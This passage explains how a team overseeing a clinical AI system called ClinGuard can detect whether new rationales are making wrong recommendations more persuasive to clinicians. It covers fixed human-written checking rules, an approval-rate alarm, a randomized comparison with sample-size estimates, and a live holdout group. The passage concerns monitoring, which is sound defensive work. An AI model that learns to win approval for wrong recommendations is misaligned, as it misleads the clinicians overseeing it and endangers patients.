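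ClinGuard has two safeguards that a developer could adapt. First, people write the rules that check the AI's proposals, and the AI's training can't alter those rules. Second, an alarm goes off when the approval rate departs from the level recorded during silent running, or reaches 100% without a recent change of policy. If clinicians' approval rate rose from 85% to 91%, it wouldn't meet the 100% condition but might meet the first. Wu and colleagues note that near-universal approval can also mean that the system has learned local practice well, so the alarm can only prompt a review.

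For a direct check, the team can take past recommendations that reviewers have already judged, including many wrong ones, and show them to some clinicians with the old rationales and to others with the new ones. If clinicians accept more of the wrong recommendations with the new rationales, those rationales are making errors more persuasive. With 50 wrong recommendations per version, each judged once, a rise in acceptance from 53% to 80% would be about three standard errors, so the team would be unlikely to miss it. Reliably detecting a 10-point rise would require nearly 400 per version.

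The team can run a less demanding version of this check in live use by keeping the old rationales for a random tenth of cases. Random assignment makes the recommendations equally accurate in both groups on average, so a lasting difference in acceptance must come from the rationales. Reviewers can then judge a random sample of accepted recommendations from each group to find out whether the additional accepted recommendations were right or wrong.
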